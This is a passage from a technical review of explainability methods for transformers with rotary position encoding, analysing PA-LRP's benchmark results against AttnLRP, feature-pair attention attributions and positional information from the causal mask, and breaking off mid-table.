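This answer justifies asking about position, but not PA-LRP's particular division of relevance. The pairing of words with rotations varies from text to text, and its effect depends on the angle between two tokens. A rule that always gives the rotation half of the relevance ignores that angle. It also has the same problem that You and colleagues identified in AttnLRP's rules for products, because the share depends on how the program arranges the multiplications.

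If position is treated as fixed, relevance should show which words the output depended on, given where they stood. You test this kind of explanation by replacing a word and leaving the others in place. If position is treated as an input, relevance should show how much the output depended on the words' arrangement, which you test by keeping the words and changing their positions.

The first question suits someone who wants to know whether a hiring model relied on an applicant's name. Treating the rotation as fixed is the better choice there, because relevance credited to position would not show whether the name itself mattered. The second question suits someone who suspects that a model favors whichever answer comes first in a multiple-choice list, since an explanation that covers only content would miss that preference.

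PA-LRP's final score adds a token's content relevance to its positional relevance. A token with 5 units of content relevance and 1 of positional relevance therefore gets the same total, 6, as a token with 1 unit of content relevance and 5 of positional relevance. Someone checking the hiring model would want to tell these two tokens apart. They could do so by showing the content scores beside the version that Bakish and colleagues compute from positional relevance alone.

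## Does crediting the rotation make explanations more faithful?

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP in perturbation tests on four language models with rotary encoding, and PA-LRP did better in nearly all of them. Most of the gains are small, and the tests don't show whether they come from accounting for position. The figures below come from the June 2025 preprint, and the final tables may differ. Bakish and colleagues repeat in the NeurIPS abstract their claim that the method significantly outperforms earlier ones.

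### The tests and their scores

A generation test usually starts with an empty text and adds tokens, most relevant first. A pruning test starts with the full text and removes tokens, least relevant first. The preprint takes both tests from earlier papers and doesn't describe them in detail.

Each test produces two scores. AUAC, the area under the activation curve, measures how strongly the model favors the right answer as the share of visible tokens changes, and higher is better. AU-MSE, the area under the mean squared error, measures how far the model's output for the partial text is from its output for the full text, and lower is better. Output scale differs between models and tasks, so AU-MSE can be used to compare methods only on the same model and task.

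If a partial text makes the model more confident in its answer than the full text does, AUAC improves and AU-MSE gets worse.

Three of the models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, a quantized copy of it (which stores the weights with fewer bits) and the much smaller TinyLlama. All three classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The fourth, Llama 3 8B, answered multiple-choice questions and predicted the next token of Wikipedia texts without further training. In the table, "position" stands for a variant of PA-LRP that uses only the relevance in the sinks, and "combined" for the full method. These are the generation results:

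| Model and task | AUAC, AttnLRP | AUAC, position | AUAC, combined | AU-MSE, AttnLRP | AU-MSE, position | AU-MSE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Quantized Llama 2 7B, IMDB | 0.774 | 0.758 | 0.785 | 11.348 | 10.730 | 10.137 |
| TinyLlama, IMDB | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
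| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

The combined method beats AttnLRP in every row. Its AUAC is higher by 0.003 to 0.017, but the tables give no margins of error, so the smallest differences could be noise. The gains on Wikipedia text are about 0.5% in AUAC and 3% in AU-MSE. Bakish and colleagues suggest that shifts in relevance matter less to the prediction when texts are long.

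The preprint reports its largest improvement incorrectly. It states that the combined method lowers the generation AU-MSE by 14.5% for Llama 2 7B, 10.6% for the quantized copy and 51.41% for TinyLlama. The first two figures fit the table, but the third is for the position-only variant, which lowers the error from 8.065 to 3.918. The combined method lowers it to 4.915, a reduction of 39%.

### Why the largest gain disappears in the pruning test

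These are the pruning results for the same models:

| Model and task | AUAC, AttnLRP | AUAC, position | AUAC, combined | AU-MSE, AttnLRP | AU-MSE, position | AU-MSE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, IMDB | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.790 | 6.548 | 6.823 | 6.325 |
| Quantized Llama 2 7B, IMDB | 0.767 | 0.758 | 0.778 | 10.067 | 10.774 | 9.685 |
| TinyLlama, IMDB | 0.792 | 0.788 | 0.805 | 4.030 | 3.947 | 4.082 |
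| Llama 3 8B, multiple choice | 0.354 | 0.364 | 0.368 | 68.856 | 63.141 | 63.424 |
| Llama 3 8B, next token | 0.559 | 0.556 | 0.561 | 42.003 | 40.800 | 40.735 |

On TinyLlama, the combined method's AU-MSE is now slightly worse than AttnLRP's, 4.082 against 4.030. Bakish and colleagues nevertheless write that their method scores better than the baseline across all metrics. For the two larger IMDB models, the gain in AU-MSE shrinks from 14.5% to 3.4% for one and from 10.7% to 3.8% for the other.

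The large difference between the two tests is odd. If both rank the tokens in the same way, they go through the same partial texts in opposite order, so when 30% of a review is visible, both show the 30% of tokens with the highest relevance. The position-only scores fit this, since their AUAC is the same in both tests for all three IMDB models. But for AttnLRP on TinyLlama, AU-MSE is 8.065 in one test and 4.030 in the other.

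Negative relevance is a likely reason. Earlier versions of the pruning test rank tokens by the absolute value of their relevance, while the generation test puts the most positive tokens first. Suppose a review has three tokens, "wonderful" with a relevance of 5, "dull" with −3 and "film" with 0.1, and the model's logit for "positive" is their sum, 2.1. With two tokens visible, the signed ranking keeps "wonderful" and "film", which gives a logit of 5.1, a probability of 0.994 for "positive" and a squared error of 9. The ranking by absolute value keeps "wonderful" and "dull", which gives a logit of 2, a probability of 0.881 and a squared error of 0.01.

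A signed ranking should therefore have a higher AUAC and a higher AU-MSE. AttnLRP's IMDB results show this pattern, with both scores higher in generation than in pruning for all three models. Position-only relevance has no negative values, so both ways of ranking give the same order.

If this explanation is right, the 51% gain comes mostly from comparing a signed ranking with an unsigned one. In the pruning test, position-only relevance improves on AttnLRP's AU-MSE for TinyLlama by only 2%. AttnLRP users could probably get most of the gain by ranking tokens by absolute relevance, without crediting position.

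The combined method, PA-LRP, shows a weaker form of the same pattern. On TinyLlama, its AU-MSE is 4.915 in generation and 4.082 in pruning. According to the printed formula, PA-LRP drops negative values from both content and position, so its ranking should also be the same in both tests. The experiments may have kept negative content relevance despite the formula.

On Llama 3, by contrast, the gap between generation and pruning is about the same for all three methods, so the sign of the relevance can't explain why PA-LRP does better there. On multiple-choice questions, the combined method's AU-MSE is nearly 8% below AttnLRP's in both tests, and its AUAC is 3% to 4% higher. These results are the best evidence in the preprint that some part of PA-LRP helps on a rotary model.

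### Position-only relevance also contains content

Position-only relevance does about as well as AttnLRP, which Bakish and colleagues call surprising and take as evidence of how important the positional signal is. On multiple-choice questions, position-only relevance beats AttnLRP on every score. The combined method, which adds content relevance, has a slightly worse (higher) AU-MSE on these questions than position-only relevance.

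The result is less surprising because a rotation's relevance is a share of the relevance of the rotated query and key. Those vectors contain the token's content, and their relevance depends on what the attended tokens contribute to the output.

The earlier two-token head, with values 4 and 1, shows how much content affects the relevance credited to the rotations. AttnLRP gives the scores relevances of 1.694 and −1.595. A quarter of each goes to the rotation of its key, so the first token's rotation receives 0.423 and the second's receives −0.399.

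If we swap the two values and change nothing else, the scores and attention weights stay the same, but the relevances of the scores become −1.694 and 1.595, and the rotations receive −0.423 and 0.399. If we add up each key's share before dropping negatives, the position-only map moves from the first token to the second. It moves because the second token now has the value that raises the output, even though the tokens' positions, queries, keys and rotations are unchanged.

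We could make such a map even for a model without a position encoding. We would multiply every query and key by the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and apply PA-LRP's rule to that matrix. The identity matrix would receive half of the relevance, just as a rotation does. The resulting "positional" map might do well in a perturbation test, although the matrix contains no information about position.

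The perturbation tests can't separate position from content either, because they hide tokens without rearranging them. The preprint reports no test that changes positions directly. With rotary encoding, a tester could leave every token visible and change the position numbers that set the rotation angles, starting with the tokens that have the most positional relevance. If positional relevance is faithful, these changes should affect the output more than equally large changes to other tokens' positions.

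Position-only relevance may still be useful as a measure of what passes through the queries and keys. In all ten comparisons, the combined method has a higher AUAC than either AttnLRP or position-only relevance. The two therefore seem to contain somewhat different information about which tokens matter, whether or not that information is about position.

### The effect of adding up layers

PA-LRP's improvement could also come from summing positive relevance across all layers, since AttnLRP reads relevance only at the token embeddings.

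An ablation, a test that removes one part of a method, suggests that adding up layers matters a great deal. Bakish and colleagues ran PA-LRP on Llama 2 7B without what they call the multi-sink approach, which keeps a separate sink for each layer and adds only positive contributions. AttnLRP's results for the same model are included for comparison:

| Method | Generation AUAC | Generation AU-MSE | Pruning AUAC | Pruning AU-MSE |
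|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 6.521 | 0.790 | 6.325 |
| PA-LRP without multi-sink | 0.759 | 7.124 | 0.758 | 7.158 |
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 7.629 | 0.777 | 6.548 |

Bakish and colleagues report that the multi-sink approach improves results by 7%, which is about the average over the four columns. They don't mention that PA-LRP without the multi-sink approach is worse than AttnLRP on three of the four scores. On this model, crediting the rotation helped only when combined with the positive sum over layers.

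The ablation doesn't show whether the positive sum would help without positional relevance. Testing this would require applying the same sum to AttnLRP, for example by taking the relevance of the value vectors in each layer, dropping the negative amounts and adding the rest to AttnLRP's usual scores. Rotary encoding isn't applied to the value vectors, so if this version matched PA-LRP, the gain would not come from the rotation.

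Another version could use the unrotated queries and keys. If a method treats the rotation as a fixed matrix, each pair of components has the same total relevance before and after rotation. Summing each pair before dropping negative values would therefore give the same map for the unrotated vectors as for the rotated ones. PA-LRP's positional map, computed with the same summing, would have scores half as large. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the "content" and "positional" maps would get identical results in a perturbation test.

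The ablation also seems to change two things at once, because the description of the multi-sink approach includes both the separate sinks and the removal of negative values. The ablation uses only Llama 2 7B on IMDB, so we can't infer from it what produced the gain on multiple-choice questions.

### Image models

Bakish and colleagues also tested PA-LRP on three sizes of DeiT. DeiT uses an additive encoding, so this tests the rule for sums and gives no evidence about rotary encoding.

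Masking the least relevant patches first preserved the model's predictions better with PA-LRP than with AttnLRP, by 3.97 points on average. Masking the most relevant patches first should make the predictions fail quickly, and on this test PA-LRP did worse in three of six comparisons, by at most 1.2 points.

A segmentation test turns each heatmap into a black-and-white mask and compares it with a labeled outline of the object. The usual score is the area of their overlap divided by the total area they cover. PA-LRP raised this score from 50.1 to 51.4 for the Base model, from 50.0 to 51.7 for Small and from 52.9 to 55.9 for Tiny. Bakish and colleagues observe that positional relevance spreads over the whole object, while AttnLRP highlights a few patches, such as a bird's beak.

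A heatmap that outlines an object better isn't necessarily a more faithful explanation. If a model recognizes birds by their beaks, a heatmap that marks only the beak is correct but gets a low segmentation score. A correct heatmap would also score low if a model recognized boats by the water around them, which is one of the cases where Bakish and colleagues expect position to matter.

DeiT has only one sink per token, so its gains can't come from adding up positional relevance over many layers. The gains suggest that crediting an added position vector can help, though removing negative values may also have contributed.

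### Evidence from other researchers

A limited search of work from late 2025 and 2026 found no replication of PA-LRP, no comparison with it by other researchers and no published criticism of its experiments. Several papers from this period test related methods, and some of their results are indirectly relevant to PA-LRP.

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a method that gives position no relevance and does well on rotary models. The method starts with the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the correct next token and carries it backward through the layers. A token's relevance is the dot product of the resulting vector with the token's embedding. Where the method passes through a query or key, it undoes the rotation with the inverse matrix, which is the fixed-matrix treatment described earlier.

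To test the method, Jantsch and colleagues replaced token embeddings with zeros. Their total score is the probability of the correct token when only the most relevant tokens remain, minus its probability when those tokens are missing, averaged over different numbers of tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 30.2 on IMDB reviews, 74.8 on questions about a given text and 28.1 on factual statements. The best competing scores were 11.9, 72.4 and 19.6, all from simple attention weights.

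The comparison also included integrated gradients and gradient times input, but not AttnLRP or PA-LRP. The experiment shows that a method can identify important tokens in a rotary model quite well without positional relevance, but since those two methods were missing, it doesn't show that positional relevance is useless.

The method lets users adjust the relative weight of two kinds of path through the network. Content paths run through the values and the corresponding part of the feed-forward network. Control paths run through the queries, keys and feed-forward gates, which determine how much of the content gets through. On factual statements, input attribution worked best with 50% to 70% of the weight on the content paths.

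This suggests another explanation for PA-LRP's gains. PA-LRP adds a sum of query and key relevance from every layer, which gives these paths more weight in the final score. That could improve token rankings even if none of the added relevance reflects position. However, the finding about balance comes from a different method, and the main experiment changed the weights of the feed-forward gates along with those of the queries and keys.

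Jantsch and colleagues also report a normalized gap between the summed relevance of the inputs and the target logit of 0.73 for their method and 1.01 for gradient times input, where zero would mean exact conservation. A method can thus do well in perturbation tests while violating conservation badly, which weakens the argument that PA-LRP explains models better because it conserves relevance.

You and colleagues' criticism of the softmax rule also applies to PA-LRP, because all the relevance that reaches the rotations passes through that rule. They found the rule most harmful in BERT's middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's rules could be more helpful in the earlier ones. PA-LRP counts relevance from all layers equally. A version that used only the early layers might do better, but BERT doesn't use rotary encoding, so someone would have to test this on a model that does.

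The evidence for PA-LRP's gains comes only from perturbation tests. These tests can favor a different method than leave-one-out scores do, as they did on SST. The search found no comparison of PA-LRP with leave-one-out scores.

Lee and Millan Arias compared DynamicLRP with AttnLRP but not with PA-LRP. On an image transformer, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 for the area between the perturbation curves. They did not test faithfulness on a rotary model.

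*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) offers a more useful template for future tests. It applies LRP to models of gene activity in individual cells, including two built on the rotary language models Gemma 2 and Pythia. The researchers ranked genes by relevance in one set of cells, masked them in that order in another, and used the results to choose the most faithful combination of LRP rules for each model. LRP was more faithful than the other explanation methods on every model they tried.

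The same procedure could compare different rules for the rotation. A tester would run three methods on one rotary model, treating negative scores the same way in each: AttnLRP with the rotation as a fixed matrix, AttnLRP with a positive sum of value relevance over the layers, and PA-LRP. If PA-LRP still did best, the tester would then change the position numbers of the tokens that PA-LRP ranks highest.

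## How do methods that explain attention scores handle the rotation?

PA-LRP measures how much relevance passes through a token's queries and keys. Other methods are meant to explain why a head attended to one token rather than another. They break an attention score into contributions from recognizable pieces of content, and in a rotary model those contributions change with the distance between the tokens.

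This work grew out of a gap in attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, introduced these diagrams of how a language model computes one particular output. Most of a graph's nodes are features, which are directions in the model's internal vectors that often correspond to a concept, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The edges show how strongly one feature directly affects another.

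To make these effects linear, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention weights constant, as Ali and colleagues do in LRP. The graph then shows what information a head moved between tokens, but not why the head attended where it did. For example, when a small model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the word works mainly by changing attention patterns, which the graph leaves out.

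### A score as a sum over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing part with a method called QK attributions, named after the queries (Q) and keys (K). It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few features. For the residual stream at position m, this gives

xₘ = Σ c_a v_a + bias + error

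where v_a is the direction of feature a and c_a is how strongly it is active. The vector xₙ at the key's position is a similar sum over features b. Without rotation, the attention score is xₘᵀW_QᵀW_K xₙ, and multiplying out the two sums gives one term for each pair of features:

c_a c_b · v_aᵀW_QᵀW_K v_b

Together with the terms for the biases and errors, these add up exactly to the score. Each term belongs to a pair of features, so the method, unlike the uniform rule, never has to divide a product between the query and the key.

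Kamath and colleagues applied QK attributions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The earlier attribution graph showed only that the model had copied "Sally" from the first sentence. The QK attributions showed that the heads that copied it attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

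To test this, the researchers chose the heads most responsible for carrying "Sally" forward, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only where these heads computed their keys. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. This shows that the features affect where the heads attend, so the explanation is supported by an experiment as well as by large scores.

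A second experiment gave a similar result. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one in the queries of certain heads, those heads' attention to "banana" changed and the answer became "No".

The method explains each attention score separately, but after the softmax, a token's attention weight depends on the other tokens' scores too. A user who wants to know why a head attended mostly to one token has to compare that token's score with the others by hand. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

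They also leave position out of their analysis. They explain in a footnote that rotary encoding changes the linear map between the two tokens according to their positions, so the scores contain positional information that is absent from the residual stream. They expect the basic idea to extend to all common kinds of attention but do not write out the extension. In the "Aunt Sally" example, they note that position probably matters when a text contains several names with titles, and leave the question for future work.

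### Adding the rotation

The extension takes one step. With RoPE, R(n−m) stands between the query and the key, so the term for a pair of features becomes

c_a c_b · v_aᵀW_QᵀR(n−m)W_K v_b

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) derive the same rotated matrix for whole token vectors in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. We applied it to the feature pairs of QK attributions ourselves, and the calculations below are also ours. The rotation is linear, so the terms still add up exactly to the score, but each pair of features now has a different coefficient at every offset.

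In the first "Aunt Sally" text, Kamath and colleagues found that heads attend from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because a "first name" feature in the query matches a "title before a name" feature in the key. In the phrase "Uncle Bob and Aunt Sally", with one token per word, "Uncle" is also a title before a name. If the two titles have the same key, unrotated QK attributions give them the same score and can't explain why "Sally" should attend to "Aunt" rather than "Uncle".

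"Aunt" is one place before "Sally", and "Uncle" is four places before "Sally". As in the running example, the query of "Sally" is (2, 1) and the key of each title is (1, 2).

Now suppose that the query is the sum of a "first name" feature, which contributes (2, 0), and a "woman" feature, which contributes (0, 1). The key is the sum of a "title" feature, (1, 0), and a "relative" feature, (0, 2). These features are invented, and they give four pairs:

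| Query feature and key feature | No rotation | "Aunt", offset 1 | "Uncle", offset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First name and title | 2 | 1.732 | −1 |
| First name and relative | 0 | 2 | 3.464 |
| Woman and title | 0 | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| Woman and relative | 2 | 1.732 | −1 |
| Score | 4 | 4.964 | 0.598 |

The pair "first name" and "title" raises the attention score for "Aunt", at offset 1, but lowers it for "Uncle", at offset 4, so labeling the pair as one that raises attention would be wrong for "Uncle". Leaving out the rotation also misses the contribution of "first name" and "relative". Their unrotated term is zero because the two features point in perpendicular directions, but with the rotation included, this pair makes the largest contribution at both offsets.

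Subtracting the unrotated term from the rotated one gives a positional part for each pair:

c_a c_b · v_aᵀW_Qᵀ[R(n−m) − R(0)]W_K v_b

| Query feature and key feature | Positional part, "Aunt" | Positional part, "Uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| First name and title | −0.268 | −3 |
| First name and relative | 2 | 3.464 |
| Woman and title | −0.5 | −0.866 |
| Woman and relative | −0.268 | −3 |
| Sum | 0.964 | −3.402 |

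The sums match the difference calculated earlier between the whole score with and without rotation. The separate terms are more informative because they show that the total of 0.964 for "Aunt" combines a gain of 2 with losses of about 1.04.

This positional part still depends on the choice of baseline, since it treats offset 0 as the absence of position. The choice does not matter when we compare two keys with the same content. The score of "Aunt" exceeds that of "Uncle" by 4.366, and any baseline that depends only on content cancels from that difference, so position accounts for all of it. Such comparisons are often what a user needs, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

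### Which feature pairs change most

In a real head, each feature spreads over many pairs of components that rotate at different speeds. The faster the rotation, the sooner a feature pair's term changes sign as the offset grows. Suppose two features are perfectly aligned in the fastest pair of components, which turns by 1 radian per token, and contribute 1 to the score at offset 0. They contribute 0.540 at offset 1, −0.416 at offset 2 and −0.990 at offset 3. If they are instead aligned in a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token, their contribution is still above 0.999 at offset 3 and first turns negative at offset 158.

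Unrotated feature scores may therefore describe heads that match content over short distances fairly well, since Barbero and colleagues suspect that Gemma 7B uses its slow components for that purpose. The scores are less reliable for heads that attend by position, because those heads rely on the fast components. Over long distances, even the slow components rotate enough to change the score. *HiSA* (2026) points out that a small change in word order can considerably alter the score of a distant key, and it proposes a form of attention that omits the parts of the score that have rotated too far.

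The bias in the sparse autoencoder's sum is the same for every token, so the term that pairs the query's bias with the key's bias depends only on the offset, not on the words. Models that add a bias when they compute queries and keys have a similar term, which appears in the expansion by Franco and colleagues for Pythia, a family of rotary language models. These terms show how a head would weight tokens by distance without any information about what they are. They resemble the purely positional term that an additive encoding produces, but how much of the score they include depends on how the autoencoder divides each vector between its bias and its features.

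### One matrix for each head, or one for each offset

Some methods look for features in the weights by applying singular value decomposition to the matrix W_QᵀW_K. This writes the matrix as a sum of terms, each pairing one query-side direction with one key-side direction. When a head is trained to attend to certain features, its singular directions often align with those features, as *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) shows in a small artificial model.

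With RoPE, the matrix is different for every offset, and W_QᵀW_K is only the matrix for offset 0. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella therefore repeated their experiment on 16-token texts with a head that has five rotating pairs. The fastest pair makes a full turn in about six tokens and the slowest in about 251. In this study, which they call preliminary, singular directions could still line up with features, both those the head should match at any distance and those whose match should depend on distance.

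*SVD-Attention* (2026) acknowledges the difficulty but uses the unrotated matrix of Llama 2 7B as a "diagnostic proxy". It aims to simplify a head by keeping only some of the singular directions. The resulting error in the score stays below a bound that is the same at every position. Using the unrotated matrix is easier to defend here than in an explanation, because the simplified model still rotates its queries and keys when it computes the scores.

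ACC++, a method by Franco, Rohr and colleagues, uses one matrix for each head and still includes the rotation. It first transforms each token's vector so that multiplying it by W_Q or W_K gives the already rotated query or key. The fixed matrix W_QᵀW_K then produces the correct score. This works as long as W_Q and W_K lose no dimension of the head's queries and keys, a condition the researchers checked in GPT-2 and in two rotary models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B.

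ACC++ also accounts for competition between tokens. It splits the transformed vectors into contributions from earlier parts of the model along each singular direction. It ranks these contributions by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, then removes them, starting with the highest-ranked, until the weight falls below a threshold. It treats the removed contributions as the cause of the head's attention.

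By our calculation, the share of the score along each singular direction can depend on absolute position, even though the total score depends only on the offset. If the singular directions coincide with the two coordinates in the running example, their contributions swap when the tokens move from positions 5 and 3 to positions 2 and 0, as shown earlier. ACC++ could therefore identify a different cause for the same attention after the whole text moves by three places.

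An earlier version of the method used separate matrices for different positions, but Franco and colleagues dropped them to simplify the code. Using a matrix for each offset would avoid the dependence on absolute position, but each matrix would need its own singular value decomposition. QK attributions avoid this trade-off because their features come from an autoencoder. The user only has to rotate the key side by the offset before taking the dot product.

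An easy way to test how much this matters for ACC++ would be to add the same number to every token's position, which should leave the reported causes unchanged. Automatic descriptions passed a statistical test for 63% of the ACC++ signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia and 31% in Gemma. Pythia and Gemma, the two rotary models, did worse, but the models differ in many other ways, so these figures are weak evidence about rotation.

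### Vectors from before or after the rotation

For other methods, it is hard to tell whether the researchers took queries and keys from before or after the rotation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B, which both use rotary encoding. Its formulas multiply W_Q xₘ by W_K xₙ without a rotation, and it does not state where in the computation the researchers recorded the vectors.

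One method averages the products of query and key components separately for pairs that share a feature and pairs that don't, then takes the difference between the two averages. This difference shows the directions in which the head matches that feature. In an artificial task, the method recovered the correct number of directions for each feature as long as the head had enough dimensions for all of them. The head had no position encoding, so the test doesn't cover rotation.

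In one experiment, the researchers told the language models which of nine objects was in each lettered box and asked which box held a particular object. They found two or three directions for the order in which an object and its box appear, and nine or ten for the object's identity. They then swapped the components of two boxes' keys along these directions. Swapping either set moved some of the attention from the correct box to the other one, and swapping both moved most of it.

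What the result means depends on whether the vectors come from before or after the rotation. If they come from before, the exchange alters only content, but the scores that Lee and colleagues divide between order and identity are those for offset 0. If they come from after, the scores are the ones the model used, but each key also contains its position. The third box always appears in roughly the same part of the text, so some of what looks like a feature for "third" could be the rotation itself.

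Rotation can't explain the whole finding. The query always comes from the last token, so its rotation hardly varies from one text to another. The queries still form clusters according to the order of the object in question, so that information must come from content. Lee and colleagues could settle whether rotation explains the rest by stating whether they recorded the vectors before or after rotation, or by repeating the analysis on both versions.

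In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe Anthropic's tool for studying attention heads, which computes QK attributions for any pair of tokens. They used it mainly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and also offer a demonstration on Gemma 3 1B, a rotary model. They do not mention rotation, so it remains unclear how the attributions handle it.

One of their case studies concerns a head that attends to places that do not belong together. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to a country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. They then compared the head's queries for countries with its keys for cities, after subtracting the average query and the average key. Countries and their own cities had an average cosine similarity of −0.47, so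 their vectors pointed in partly opposite directions. For countries and the foreign cities, the average was 0.01.

Taking the vectors before or after a rotation would hardly change this comparison. The queries came from texts such as "The country France" and the keys from texts such as "The city Paris is well known", so the name is the third word in both. Two vectors at the same position rotate by the same angle, which leaves their cosine similarity unchanged. But the comparison is then at offset 0, while in the test sentences the country comes at least five tokens after every city. The 98% result is better evidence about a rotary head, because the model computes those attention weights at the real distances.

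Luger and colleagues released the display part of the program and a specification of the server behind it. Anyone who builds the server for another rotary model has to add the rotation to the QK attributions.

Llama Scope 2, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, adds replacement attention units, which are meant to be easier to interpret, to attribution graphs for Qwen3 1.7B. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes how users can select a unit to see which features, and which pairs of query and key features, contributed most to its attention. The description does not mention rotation, although Qwen3 uses it.

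The units' design suggests that rotation matters for them too. According to *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025), a group of units shares its query and key weights and is almost identical to an ordinary attention head in this respect. If the units also rotate their queries and keys as ordinary Qwen3 heads do, the tracing must include the rotation at the actual offset for the lists of feature pairs to be correct.

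### Feature tables without a text

Researchers can also compute scores for feature pairs from the weights alone, without running the model. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) does this to find features that specialize in directing attention. It applies a softmax to each query feature's scores to simulate how the feature would divide its attention among all possible key features. Scores computed this way involve no tokens and therefore no offset, so researchers have to choose an offset for a rotary model.

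Informal tables for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B show the scores at offset 0 because the rotation was deliberately left out. In the layer's first head, the largest listed score is about 0.10 in magnitude, compared with 0.33 in another head. A separate check that varied the distance suggested that the first head attends mostly to the previous token, so its feature pairs might score higher at offset 1, and some might change sign. Listing every pair at offsets of 0, 1, 10 and 100 would show which entries remain accurate at nonzero offsets.

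If a tool works on actual texts, a user can check whether it includes the rotation by comparing the sum of its terms for all feature pairs, biases and errors with the attention score the model computed.

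## Does the rotation carry all the positional information in a model?

In a language model with a causal mask, the rotation does not carry all the positional information. It makes an attention score depend only on the offset between two tokens, as long as their query and key vectors stay the same. But *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found that attention in rotary models also depends on how far the tokens are from the start of the text. The paper traces this to the causal mask and to position-dependent vectors in the residual stream, and PA-LRP has no relevance sink for either.

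### Position from the causal mask

Counting from 0, a query at position m can attend to m + 1 tokens. Suppose the scores depend only on the offset, so that sₘₙ = f(m − n). The attention weight is then

aₘₙ = exp(f(m − n)) / [exp(f(0)) + exp(f(1)) + … + exp(f(m))]

The numerator of the attention weight depends only on the offset, but the denominator gains a term at each later position. In a text that repeats a single token, with the query (2, 1), the key (1, 2) and a rotation of 30 degrees per position, the score for the previous token is always 4.964. Its attention weight is 0.724 for the query at position 1, 0.482 at position 2, 0.451 at position 3 and 0.448 at position 10. The term added at position 2 causes most of the drop.

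Over several layers, the mask also favors early tokens. Suppose a model has no residual connections, and each of three tokens attends equally to itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, the last token's vector is an equal mix of all three tokens. After two layers, 61% of it comes from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third, because the vectors it attends to already contain the first token. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) concludes that this effect counteracts the decline with distance that RoPE can cause within a layer, so deeper models favor initial tokens more.

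If the three tokens have equal values, Ali and colleagues' rule attributes these differences to the words, as it does with differences caused by the rotation.

### Position in the residual stream

Attention can write a token's position into the residual stream. Suppose a head attends evenly to the current token and all earlier ones, and its value is 1 for a special token that marks the start of the text and 0 for every other token. Its output at position m is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.5 at position 1 and 0.1 at position 9. Later layers compute their queries and keys from vectors that include this number.

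Write the vector at position m as xₘ = tₘ + pₘ, where pₘ is the part that depends on position. The score in the next layer is

[W_Q(tₘ + pₘ)]ᵀ R(n − m) W_K(tₙ + pₙ)

The rotation still depends only on the offset, but pₘ and pₙ depend on the positions themselves, so a rotary model can have something like an additive encoding. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) similarly divides each of a model's internal vectors into a positional vector shared by all texts and a semantic vector specific to each text.

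The token at position 0 is a convenient reference point for the model. Under a causal mask it attends only to itself, so its vector in every layer depends only on its own embedding. Llama and Mistral automatically put the same start token there. When Ruscio and colleagues ran eight texts through each model, the vector at position 0 was identical across texts in every layer they measured, and about 14 times as long as a typical vector in the middle of a text.

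The start token is usually an attention sink, which means that all later tokens give it a large share of their attention. When the researchers moved it to position 8, the sink moved with it. In the head that attended to it most, the moved token received an average attention weight of 0.92 in Llama and 0.94 in Mistral. Position still matters somewhat, since position 0 in Llama kept a weight of 0.59 in the head that attended most to that position.

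Qwen 2.5 has no automatic start token, so the sink forms on whatever word comes first. In two of its heads, the identity of that word explained 91% and 86% of the variation along the main direction of each head's output. A similar sink could be why LXT's attributions for Qwen 3 skew toward the first token, but this is only a guess.

### How much absolute position do the models use?

Ruscio and colleagues sampled 4,000 pairs of tokens per head from 64 Wikipedia passages, each 256 tokens long. They first fitted a regression with a separate free value for every offset, which can capture any pattern that depends on distance alone. They then added the absolute positions of the query and key, and measured leakage as the increase in R², the share of variance the regression explains. Leakage is zero if pairs with the same offset always get the same attention, for example if the pair at positions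 5 and 3 gets the same attention as the pair at positions 105 and 103.

Average leakage was below 0.02 in all three models, though one head in Mistral reached 0.241. In Llama, random tokens gave about the same average as ordinary text, so the leakage doesn't depend on the text's content.

The researchers then altered the attention computation without retraining the models. They switched the rotation off, shuffled the rotation speeds among the components, or removed the causal mask:

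| Model | Leakage, unaltered | Rotation off | Speeds shuffled | Mask removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
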